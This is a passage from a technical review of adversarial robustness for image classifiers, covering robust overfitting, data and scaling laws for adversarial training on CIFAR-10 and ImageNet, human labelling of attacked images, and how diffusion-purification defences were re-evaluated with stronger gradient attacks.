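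Early stopping probably also explains most of the first nine points of progress on the leaderboard. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 52.60% for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with plain PGD and evaluated at its best checkpoint. The 2017 network scores 8.6 points lower. It has the same listed architecture, and neither network used extra images, though the two training runs may differ in other settings.

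Rice and colleagues also tried the standard remedies for overfitting. Penalising large weights, blanking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images all left accuracy between 45% and 51% at the end of training. Only adding unlabelled images to early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone, raising accuracy to 59.8%. Larger networks also overfitted, but their best checkpoints were better than those of smaller networks.

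In the weight-perturbation experiments, a small network trained for 200 epochs resisted attack on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is always below ten points. The small network has enough capacity to be robust around images it has seen, but much of that robustness doesn't carry over to new ones.

### Why robustness takes more data

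Two years earlier, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that such a gap can be unavoidable. They studied two classes of points in d dimensions, one centred on θ and the other on −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and every coordinate of a point includes random noise with standard deviation σ. The learner has to estimate θ from examples. It can flip the sign of those from the second class, average all the examples, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

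If σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, averaging needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust accuracy of roughly 50% or less, no better than always giving the same answer.

A calculation shows why robustness takes more training examples. Take d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 4 and ε = 0.5. After training on one example, the classifier's score for a new point of the first class averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 940, so it almost never falls below zero. The attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. The true weights have size 1, but the estimated ones are mostly noise and average 3.3 in size, so the attacker can lower the score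 by about 5,000, enough to flip the answer for about 98% of points. After ten examples, much of the noise cancels and the average size falls to about 1.3. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 2,000, and more than 99% of points are still classified correctly.

On ordinary points, the errors in the weights largely cancel, just as random noise in an image does. An attacker pushes along every weight at once, including the part of each weight that is error, so the errors add up. Robustness therefore requires much more precise weights than accuracy does, which takes more data.

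The theorem assumes that the data form two round clouds of points, which photographs do not, so it can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 would need. Schmidt and colleagues also show that the requirement depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every value is either +1 or −1, applying a simple threshold removes the need for extra examples. This fits the filters that the robust MNIST network learned. The evidence that data was the bottleneck for CIFAR-10 comes from experiments that added more.

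### Half a million unlabelled photographs

CIFAR-10's creators chose and labelled its images from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, went back to that collection for more. Their method, robust self-training, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh class for everything else.
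2. Use its scores to select 50,000 images per class from the larger collection, leaving out any that are close to a test image.
3. Label these 500,000 images with an ordinary, non-robust classifier trained on CIFAR-10.
4. Train a new network adversarially on the original and the added images together.

Some of the automatic labels are wrong, but this matters little, because robustness depends mainly on giving the same answer for all images close to the original. Carmon and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, for which they had true labels. Training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with automatic labels raised it to 86.0%, and using the true labels instead gave 86.4%. A parallel paper, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), likewise found that adding unlabelled images gave over 95%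 of the improvement gained by adding the same number of labelled ones.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) report the best-controlled measurement of the effect of extra data on CIFAR-10 in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They used plain PGD to train a WideResNet-28-10 ten times on CIFAR-10 alone and ten times with 500,000 extra photographs. Robust accuracy averaged 50.80% without the extra photographs and 58.41% with them, varying by only about a quarter of a point between runs. The batch size and length of training also differed between the two setups, so a little of the 7.6-point gain may come from those changes.

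More photographs of this kind would not have helped much. Carmon and colleagues got about half the benefit from the first 100,000. Gowal and colleagues measured 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. Larger sets include lower-ranked images, which are less likely to show one of the ten classes.

### Weight perturbation, better settings and larger networks

Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the network's weights as well as the image during training. At each step, the developer finds adversarial examples, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch, by at most about 0.5% of the size of each layer's weights. The developer computes the update at these shifted weights, applies it, and then removes the shift. This favours weights that still work well after small changes. In the 2020 experiments, networks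 with such weights had a smaller gap between training and test robustness. The extra step adds about 8% to the training time.

Two comparisons add weight perturbation without changing the network or the data. Without extra images, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%. With the 500,000 photographs, it raised the accuracy of robust self-training only from 59.53% to 60.05%. The second gain was probably smaller because the photographs had already removed much of the overfitting. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) supports this explanation, since it says weight perturbation helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting.

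Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to look for other improvements and found several small ones. Weight averaging added 1.4 points without extra images and 0.7 with them. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less. A smoother activation function (the operation each unit applies to its input) added about one point, as did replacing the plain PGD loss with TRADES. Networks trained with MART, another variant of adversarial training, masked their gradients somewhat. One large MART network had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under stronger attacks.

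They then combined the measures that worked. With extra photographs and a WideResNet-28-10, the network size Carmon and colleagues had used, robust accuracy rose from 59.53% to 62.76%. Moving to a WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million weights instead of 36 million, raised it to 65.87%. Better settings and a larger network each added about three points. The large network reached 57.14% when trained without the extra photographs, so the photographs added almost nine points.

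### Images from diffusion models

When suitable photographs run short, developers can generate images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. By 2021, a network trained with 100 million such images had reached 66.10% on the leaderboard, slightly more than Gowal and colleagues had achieved with real photographs.

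Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same training method but replaced the diffusion model with a newer one, EDM. People can't see any difference between the two models' images, but EDM has a better Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images. The older model scores 3.17 and EDM 1.97, where zero means that the statistics match.

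The change raised robust accuracy from 60.73% to 63.96% for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on one million images for 800 epochs with the same batch size. A WideResNet-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs reached 66.11% with 100 million images from the older model and 70.69% with 50 million from the newer one. The images differed mainly in quality, but also in how they were labelled. Wang and colleagues used EDM to generate images for a specified class, so every image came with a label, whereas earlier groups had labelled theirs with a classifier.

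The effect of the number of images is harder to isolate. On the larger network, robust accuracy rose from 65.54% with one million images to 67.92% with five million and 70.69% with 50 million, but training also got longer at each step. On the smaller network, training on 20 million images for 2,400 epochs worked as well as training on 50 million for 1,600. When both networks were trained on one million images for 400 epochs, the larger one's robust accuracy was about two points higher.

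Synthetic images help even though the CIFAR-10 version of EDM, which generates them, learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. A classifier that sees the same images for hundreds of epochs can memorise how to resist attacks on each of them, but it can't do this when most of the images are new. Wang and colleagues draw 70% to 80% of each batch from the synthetic images and report that this eliminates robust overfitting. Each epoch still contains 50,000 images, so the extra variety doesn't lengthen training.

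Diffusion models may help train robust classifiers through their internal features as well as the images they generate. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) add a loss term that pulls the classifier's features for an attacked image towards a diffusion model's features for the same picture. They report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy beyond those from synthetic images. The diffusion features resist small changes to the image on their own, but a classifier built on them still needs adversarial training to be competitive when the attacker is allowed larger changes.

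### How far scale can go

Bigger networks and better images had both helped, but nobody knew how to divide a given amount of computation between them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked this out with more than 230 training runs. They used eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights and seven sources of synthetic images, whose FID ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. The training sets had 5, 10 or 30 million images, and four of the sources were also used for sets of 70 or 100 million. With few exceptions, each network was trained on each image only once.

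They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. It follows one that researchers had used for language models, with an added allowance for image quality, and amounts to:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Poorer images have a higher FID, which raises E and lowers B, so more of the loss cannot be removed by enlarging the network or the training set, and adding images reduces the loss by less.

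To find the constants, Bartoldson and colleagues first used the 40 runs on the best images, then set the effect of FID from three other sources. The formula also predicted the losses for two sources that they had left out. A straight line converts loss into accuracy under 40-step PGD:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

### The compute-optimal balance and the record network

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about nine times as much computation per image as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure the total at about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. For a fixed total, the formula gives the values of N and D with the lowest loss. When the synthetic images are good, N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of the computation. When the images are poor, more of any extra computation should go into the network.

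By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the number of images it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, WideResNet-82-8, on more images. It has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Its training images were also slightly better.

Their best network is a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million image views, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%. Another network, trained without any real CIFAR-10 images, still reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

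In April 2026, almost two years after publication, the network still led the RobustBench leaderboard. The leaderboard lists only submitted networks, so a higher published figure may exist. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues still described the 2023 training recipe, which Bartoldson and colleagues had also followed, as the state of the art.

### The plateau near 90%

The record network can be used to check the formula, since its training set was much larger than any used for the fit. With N = 366 million, D = 500 million and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which add up to roughly 0.70. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, close to the measured result. The calculation is approximate because the training images came from several sources and accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one point lower than under the PGD attack.

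The largest of those terms is the one that scale can't reduce. With images of the current quality, even an infinitely large network trained on an infinite supply of them would stop at about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that with perfect images (an FID of zero), such a network would still have a loss of 0.48, and its accuracy would plateau at just under 90%.

Approaching the predicted ceiling would be extremely slow. Human-level performance, which is also estimated at near 90%, would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is roughly 700 million times the 1.4 × 10²¹ operations that the record network took.

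Both predictions depend heavily on details of the fit. The formula gives an accuracy of about 89% at 10³⁰ operations, but reaching 87% would take only about 3 × 10²⁶, several thousand times fewer. The figure of 10³⁰ therefore mostly reflects how flat the curve becomes near its limit.

The limit is partly an assumption. The formula contains a constant E, so it must level off somewhere, and the data only determine where. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted two other formulas, one of which is a simple power law without a floor. At 10²⁵ operations, with the second-best set of images, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for those images. The corresponding accuracy is about 88%, compared with about 80% under the main formula. The third formula has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, compared with the main formula's 0.48, which would put the accuracy plateau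 at 87%.

The meaning of perfect images is also uncertain. No source in the experiments had an FID below 1.65, so the value at zero is an extrapolation. A generator that copied the training images would also score near zero but add nothing new. Every run used the same family of networks and the same training method. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will need better algorithms and network designs, which could change all the constants.

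The prediction of slow growth is safer than the prediction of a ceiling because it extrapolates less far beyond the data. Near the record network, the formula implies that ten times the computation adds about two points of robust accuracy.

### What people see in the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacks change what the picture shows. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned each image to a CIFAR-10 class and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the clean versions.

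The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, which gives 85.31% under the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels, but that figure is the average human error. They also apply a stricter test to single images, which counts an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident rater, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images are invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network. One attacked horse, for instance, looks like a dog. The raters could not clearly recognise anything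 in the rest.

The examples are good evidence that a change of 8/255 can alter what a small picture seems to show. The percentages are less certain, because there were only three raters, all of whom worked on the project, and CIFAR-10 images are hard to make out at 32 by 32 pixels. The raters must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so around a third of their errors on the attacked images may be unrelated to the attack.

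Bartoldson and colleagues see the agreement between the human figure and the predicted plateau as support for both, but the two numbers could easily have come out several points apart. The plateau could be 87% under another of their formulas, and the human figure depends on which images fooled one particular network. Attacks on a different network would produce different images.

Perfect robust accuracy may still be possible even if some attacked images are invalid. The benchmark scores predictions only against the original label, and a network might recover that label from traces that people overlook. "Horse" would then be marked correct for a picture that people see as a dog, which is a reason to change the test whether or not a ceiling exists.

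Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving out the photographs that the attack made invalid. On the remaining 9,273, their network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%. This may overstate the network's robustness, because AutoAttack keeps only one altered version of each photograph. A different change might have made the network misclassify an excluded photograph while leaving its subject recognisable to people. Leaving out that photograph would remove a real failure from the count.

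## Adversarial training on ImageNet

In 2016 Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples. The network resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner noted that earlier work had found adversarial training difficult at ImageNet scale. By 2025, the best published network classified more than 71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, though with a smaller perturbation limit than the one used for CIFAR-10.

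### Why ImageNet is harder

Most ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, which is 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. The extra values help an attacker under an ℓ∞ limit, because each one can be changed slightly and the effects add up. An attacker also has 999 wrong labels to aim for instead of nine, and some are very close to the right one, such as another breed of dog.

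Training on ImageNet also takes far more computation than training on CIFAR-10, because each attack step runs on about 26 times as many images. With three steps per image, a run of 300 epochs takes about 1.5 billion forward-backward passes. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) describes runs with 30 attack steps, spread over 64 or 128 graphics processors. Researchers with less hardware make the task smaller. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), for example, uses only 100 of the 1,000 classes because adversarial training takes so much computation.

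### The limit of 4/255

The usual limit on ImageNet is half the CIFAR-10 limit because a larger one lowers accuracy too much. The 30-step runs of 2019 used 16/255, and clean accuracy fell by 20 to 25 points. A ResNet-50, a standard residual network with 50 layers, dropped from 75.8% to 51.0%. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) say in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that changes above the usual limit may still be imperceptible.

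Newer networks are also less accurate when trained for larger perturbation limits. Singh and colleagues' best network trained for 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 71.7% and a robust accuracy of 33.2% at that limit. For a network of the same design trained for 4/255, the corresponding figures are 75.9% and 56.1%. Researchers probably still use the smaller limit because it leaves networks accurate enough to tell good methods from bad ones.

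ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores therefore aren't comparable, even at the same perturbation limit. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their 8/255 network on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy at the same limit was 58.2%, compared with 33.2% on ImageNet.

### Singh and colleagues' recipe

Until about 2020, most robust ImageNet networks were ResNets, which slide small filters across the image. Singh and colleagues worked with two newer designs. ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. Their training recipe has four main parts:

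1. Start from a network that someone has already trained on clean ImageNet images, instead of from random weights.
2. Replace the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a few ordinary convolutional layers. They call this a convolutional stem.
3. Use heavy data augmentation, which distorts the training images at random, blends pairs of them and pastes parts of one into another.
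4. Train for up to 300 epochs on adversarial examples from two steps of Auto-PGD at 4/255.

The table shows how two small networks, both with the convolutional stem, improved as Singh and colleagues added the other parts. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.2% | 37.6% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
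| Start from a clean-trained network | 69.1% | 42.2% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| Train for 300 epochs | 72.7% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

Robust accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points and clean accuracy by 8 to 10. Starting from clean-trained weights also made the heavy augmentation possible. When Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, training failed. The stem added about four points of robust accuracy to the fully trained ViT-S but only one to the ConvNeXt-T.

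The number of attack steps mattered much less. In 50-epoch runs, the ConvNeXt-T reached 46.4% robust accuracy with a one-step attack and 47.5% with a two-step attack. Going from two steps to three in the 300-epoch run added 0.7 points. This fits the remark by Madry and colleagues that one step can be enough when ε is small. It also means that adversarial training on ImageNet needs much less compute than the 30-step runs used.

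A larger network, ConvNeXt-B, reached 56.3% with three-step training. Singh and colleagues also improved the two-step version without further training. When they tested it on 256-by-256 images instead of the 224-by-224 size it was trained on, its robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3%, even though the attacker had about 30% more values to change.

### The ARES study

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested similar techniques one at a time for their benchmark, ARES. They trained with three PGD steps at 4/255. Their main network was Swin-S, a small Swin transformer, which processes an image in stages, from fine detail to coarse.

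Without any of the techniques, the Swin-S had 73.9% clean accuracy and 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Randomly distorting the training images raised robust accuracy to 49.7%, and then blending pairs of images raised it to 54.9%. Softening the labels, so that the network doesn't train towards complete certainty, brought it to 55.4%, and averaging the weights over time brought it to 55.6%. Clean accuracy ended at 76.6%. Blending images produced more than three-quarters of the gain in robustness, although Rice and colleagues had found that it did little to prevent robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Penalising large weights lowered robust accuracy by up to 1.7 points.

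Singh and colleagues gained five to ten points of robust accuracy by starting from a network already trained on clean images, but Liu and colleagues gained almost nothing from similar pre-training. A larger network, Swin-B, reached 57.3% from random weights and 57.4% after ordinary training on ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times the size of ImageNet. The results probably differ because Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, while Liu and colleagues trained for longer. The pre-trained Swin-B was about as robust after 100 epochs as the randomly initialised one was at the end of training, so pre-training mainly saved time.

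In one case, starting from pretrained weights lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues started a ViT-B from the image network of CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learn to match pictures with their captions. After adversarial training, its robust accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 49.7% for a ViT-B started from random weights. They think adversarial training had to rebuild most of what the network had learned.

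### Progress on the same test images

Croce and Hein found in 2020 that the few ImageNet networks they tested were significantly less robust than originally reported, so older published figures are a poor guide to progress. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own networks and older ones, using 1,000 validation images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) later used the same images to test other networks, including those of Singh and colleagues. The perturbation limit is 4/255 throughout.

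| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2019 | 63.4% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 2020 | 65.5% | 36.9% |
| XCiT-L12, a transformer | 2022 | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem (Singh and colleagues) | 2023 | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| Swin-L (Liu and colleagues) | 2023 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Robust accuracy doubled in four years. But each figure is based on only 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.5 points, which is too large to rank the last two networks with confidence. On the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, the same Swin-L scores 59.6%.

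Transformers don't owe their good results to attention, the mechanism that combines information from different patches. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B (56.8%) did about as well as one transformer, Swin-B (57.3%), and much better than another, ViT-B (49.7%). The researchers credit features that the newer designs share, such as larger filters. Their ResNets did worse (46.7% for the 152-layer version), but training may account for some of that gap. Reznik and colleagues note that the 101-layer ResNet had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the newer networks.

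An alternative to adversarial training has also come closer to matching it on ImageNet than any did on CIFAR-10. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) describes networks trained on ordinary images with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image. On the same 1,000 images, a Swin-L trained this way has 79.6% clean accuracy and 55.5% robust accuracy, about seven points below the adversarially trained Swin-L. The evidence suggests that this robustness isn't due to gradient masking, which is a risk with any method that shrinks gradients. Three of AutoAttack's four parts don't use the cross-entropy gradient that the penalty shrinks, and two further attacks raised the success rate by only 0.08%. Accuracy also falls smoothly to zero as the perturbation limit grows, as it should when an attack is working properly.

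### Training on a billion web images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended adversarial training from about a million images to more than a billion. Their method, AdvXL, saves computation by doing most of the training on small images with a weak attack. In one test, they trained a ViT-B on 112 by 112 pixel images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. The final stage raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. Training on full-size images throughout gave 54.5% but took about four times as much computation.

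Images collected from the web come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses CLIP's text network, with its weights fixed, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to turn each picture, even after an attack has altered it, into a list similar to its own caption's and different from those of other captions. This avoids the problem Liu and colleagues ran into, because the image network trains adversarially and doesn't start from CLIP's non-robust weights.

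The largest network, a ViT-g with about a billion weights, has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images. The previous best robust accuracy was 59.6%, from the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues. The ViT-g took about 15 times as much computation to train. It has no unusual components, so the AutoAttack figure should be fairly reliable.

More data helped even without longer training. Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-L on the same number of image views from ImageNet and from ImageNet-21K, and robust accuracy under PGD was 55.0% with ImageNet and 56.1% with ImageNet-21K. A larger ViT-H was no better than the ViT-L when both trained on ImageNet alone (54.8%), but it was about two points better after longer training on ImageNet-21K (60.5% against 58.3%). As on CIFAR-10, a larger network needs more images to justify its extra computation.

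Without adversarial training, scale gives little protection against AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all networks without a defence fall below 10% accuracy. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 networks trained on up to 22 billion images and found that ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by about three percentage points. Their attacks include visible masks and style changes and have no size limit, so the result isn't comparable with AutoAttack scores. It does suggest that collecting more images is also a slow way to improve other kinds of robustness.

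Synthetic images may be able to replace some of the web data. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above AdvXL. They found that the loss can oscillate during training and lead to overfitting, and they propose ways to reduce this. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends adversarial training to models that handle both images and text, applying it during CLIP's pre-training and again when teaching a model to follow instructions about pictures.

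RobustBench's ImageNet table does not reflect these results. In July 2026 it had 30 entries, and according to *VanillaBench* the highest robust accuracy was about 64%, about seven points below the figures for AdvXL and for Wu and colleagues. Two of the high-ranking entries add MeanSparse to the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L networks from ARES. On CIFAR-10, the apparent gains from MeanSparse disappeared under a stronger attack, so a small lead over the original networks on ImageNet may not be real either.

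### Do robust networks group images as people do?

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to some image changes that people also ignore, so it may have learned to process images more like people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with four adversarially trained networks from ARES: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

For each pair of networks, they searched for images that the two would confidently label differently, for instance as a lion and a race car. They varied the inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates ImageNet-like pictures, and kept the changes that increased the disagreement. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't have affected it. It produced 1,008 images covering eight classes. Sixty people each looked at 168 of them and chose between the two networks' labels, which gave ten judgements per image.

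On the images designed to make a network disagree with another, each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The average has to be 50% because the two networks being compared always disagree and each person must agree with one of them. One network can score above 50% only if another scores below it. None of the four networks stood out, which is informative because when Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored about 86%.

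They also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that were not used to make the images, so their average was not fixed at 50%. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These figures don't measure how often people and networks disagree about ordinary photographs, because the search selected images hard for robust networks.

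The study included no undefended networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the 17 networks' judgments closer to people's. An earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggests that adversarial training can have this effect. When a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people mostly agreed with the robust one. But the generated pictures lie outside the small regions around training images that adversarial training covers, so the training objective doesn't directly constrain the boundaries between classes there.

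Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people significantly more often. A comparison of so few networks could have missed a moderate relationship, but it gives no reason to treat a higher robustness score as a sign of more human-like vision.

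## Rival defences: purification, ensembles and certified methods

The best adversarially trained networks keep 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and about 71% on ImageNet at 4/255. The public leaderboard can't show whether another approach does better, because it excludes randomised defences, and several of the main rivals since 2022 rely on randomness.

### How diffusion purification works

Purification cleans an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. PixelDefend, an early version, fell to 9% accuracy in 2018. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, revived the idea with a much better model of images. Their defence, DiffPure, has three steps:

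1. Add random noise to the incoming image.
2. Use a diffusion model to remove the noise, in about 100 small steps for CIFAR-10.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step computes:

x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here x is the input image, z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t grows. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues use t = 0.1, which makes α about 0.9 with the usual settings. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, roughly five times the attacker's limit of eight.

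"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" proves that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But too much noise removes what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so the diffusion time t, which sets the amount of noise, has to be a compromise. The method is attractive because one purifier can protect any existing classifier without retraining it.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. A WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 kept 40.93% accuracy with DiffPure and 37.89% with adversarial training.

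### A gradient through a hundred steps

To attack DiffPure properly, an attacker needs the gradient through the whole purification process. Each of the 100 steps runs a large network, and storing the intermediate values from every step takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Researchers therefore used shortcuts, which weakened their attacks.

The crudest shortcut is BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity on the backward pass. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy against BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the approximation fails because a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean images, whereas blurring or JPEG compression leaves an image nearly the same.

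For their main result, Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the purification and needs little memory. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned this method because it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. They computed gradients through a shortened purification with fewer, longer steps, then tested the resulting images on the full purification.

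A third option, checkpointing, gives the exact gradient. The attacker stores only the image after each step and recomputes everything else when the backward pass reaches that step. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports errors in all the earlier implementations. In one, the purifier and the attack code rounded the diffusion time differently, so the recomputed steps didn't quite match the originals. Over 100 steps, the error grew as large as the gradient.

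The table shows DiffPure's accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, when the tester purifies each finished adversarial image once. The attacks also differ in other settings, such as the number of steps.

| How the attacker gets the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Identity in place of the purifier (BPDA) | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method (Nie and colleagues) | 70.64% |
| Checkpointing, earlier code | 62.11% |
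| Shortened purification (Lee and Kim) | 48.28% |
| Checkpointing, corrected (Kassis and colleagues) | 48.05% |
| Extra loss terms at each step (*DiffAttack* (2023)) | 46.88% |

The original figure fell by more than 20 points without any change to the defence. Adversarially trained networks of the same size now reach over 67% with the help of synthetic images.

### Why one purification is a weak test

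DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so it may label the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose an adversarial image has a 20% chance of fooling it each time. A test that purifies the image once will usually count it as a success for the defence, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of fooling the defence at least once.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) raised this problem of resubmission and used a stricter test, which counts an image as a failure if any of several purifications fails. Kassis and colleagues repeated the test with corrected gradients and ten purifications. They also proposed a stronger version of the defence, which purifies several copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Using a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, they applied both the stricter test and the majority vote to DiffPure and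 to GDMP, which steers each denoising step towards the incoming image.

| Rule for counting | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| One purification at each attack step | 35.16% | 8.59% |
| Any failure among ten | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| Majority of ten | 39.45% | 16.80% |
| Majority of 128 | 47.72% | 32.81% |

The figure in the first row is lower than the 48.05% in the previous table, partly because this attack ran for 100 steps instead of 10 and stopped as soon as a purification failed.

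The relevant row depends on the use. A login system can block someone after ten attempts, but a spam filter may let the sender try indefinitely. If the attacker has only one try, counting any failure among ten is too harsh, and the majority vote is the fairest measure of purification. An adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 scores 70.69% and gives the same answer for an image every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, but the resulting standard error of about three points is far too small to explain a gap of 23.

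On ImageNet, DiffPure achieved a robust accuracy of 29.69% with one classifier and 32.81% with another when it took a majority vote over eight purified copies of each image. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% and 43.18% for the same two classifiers.

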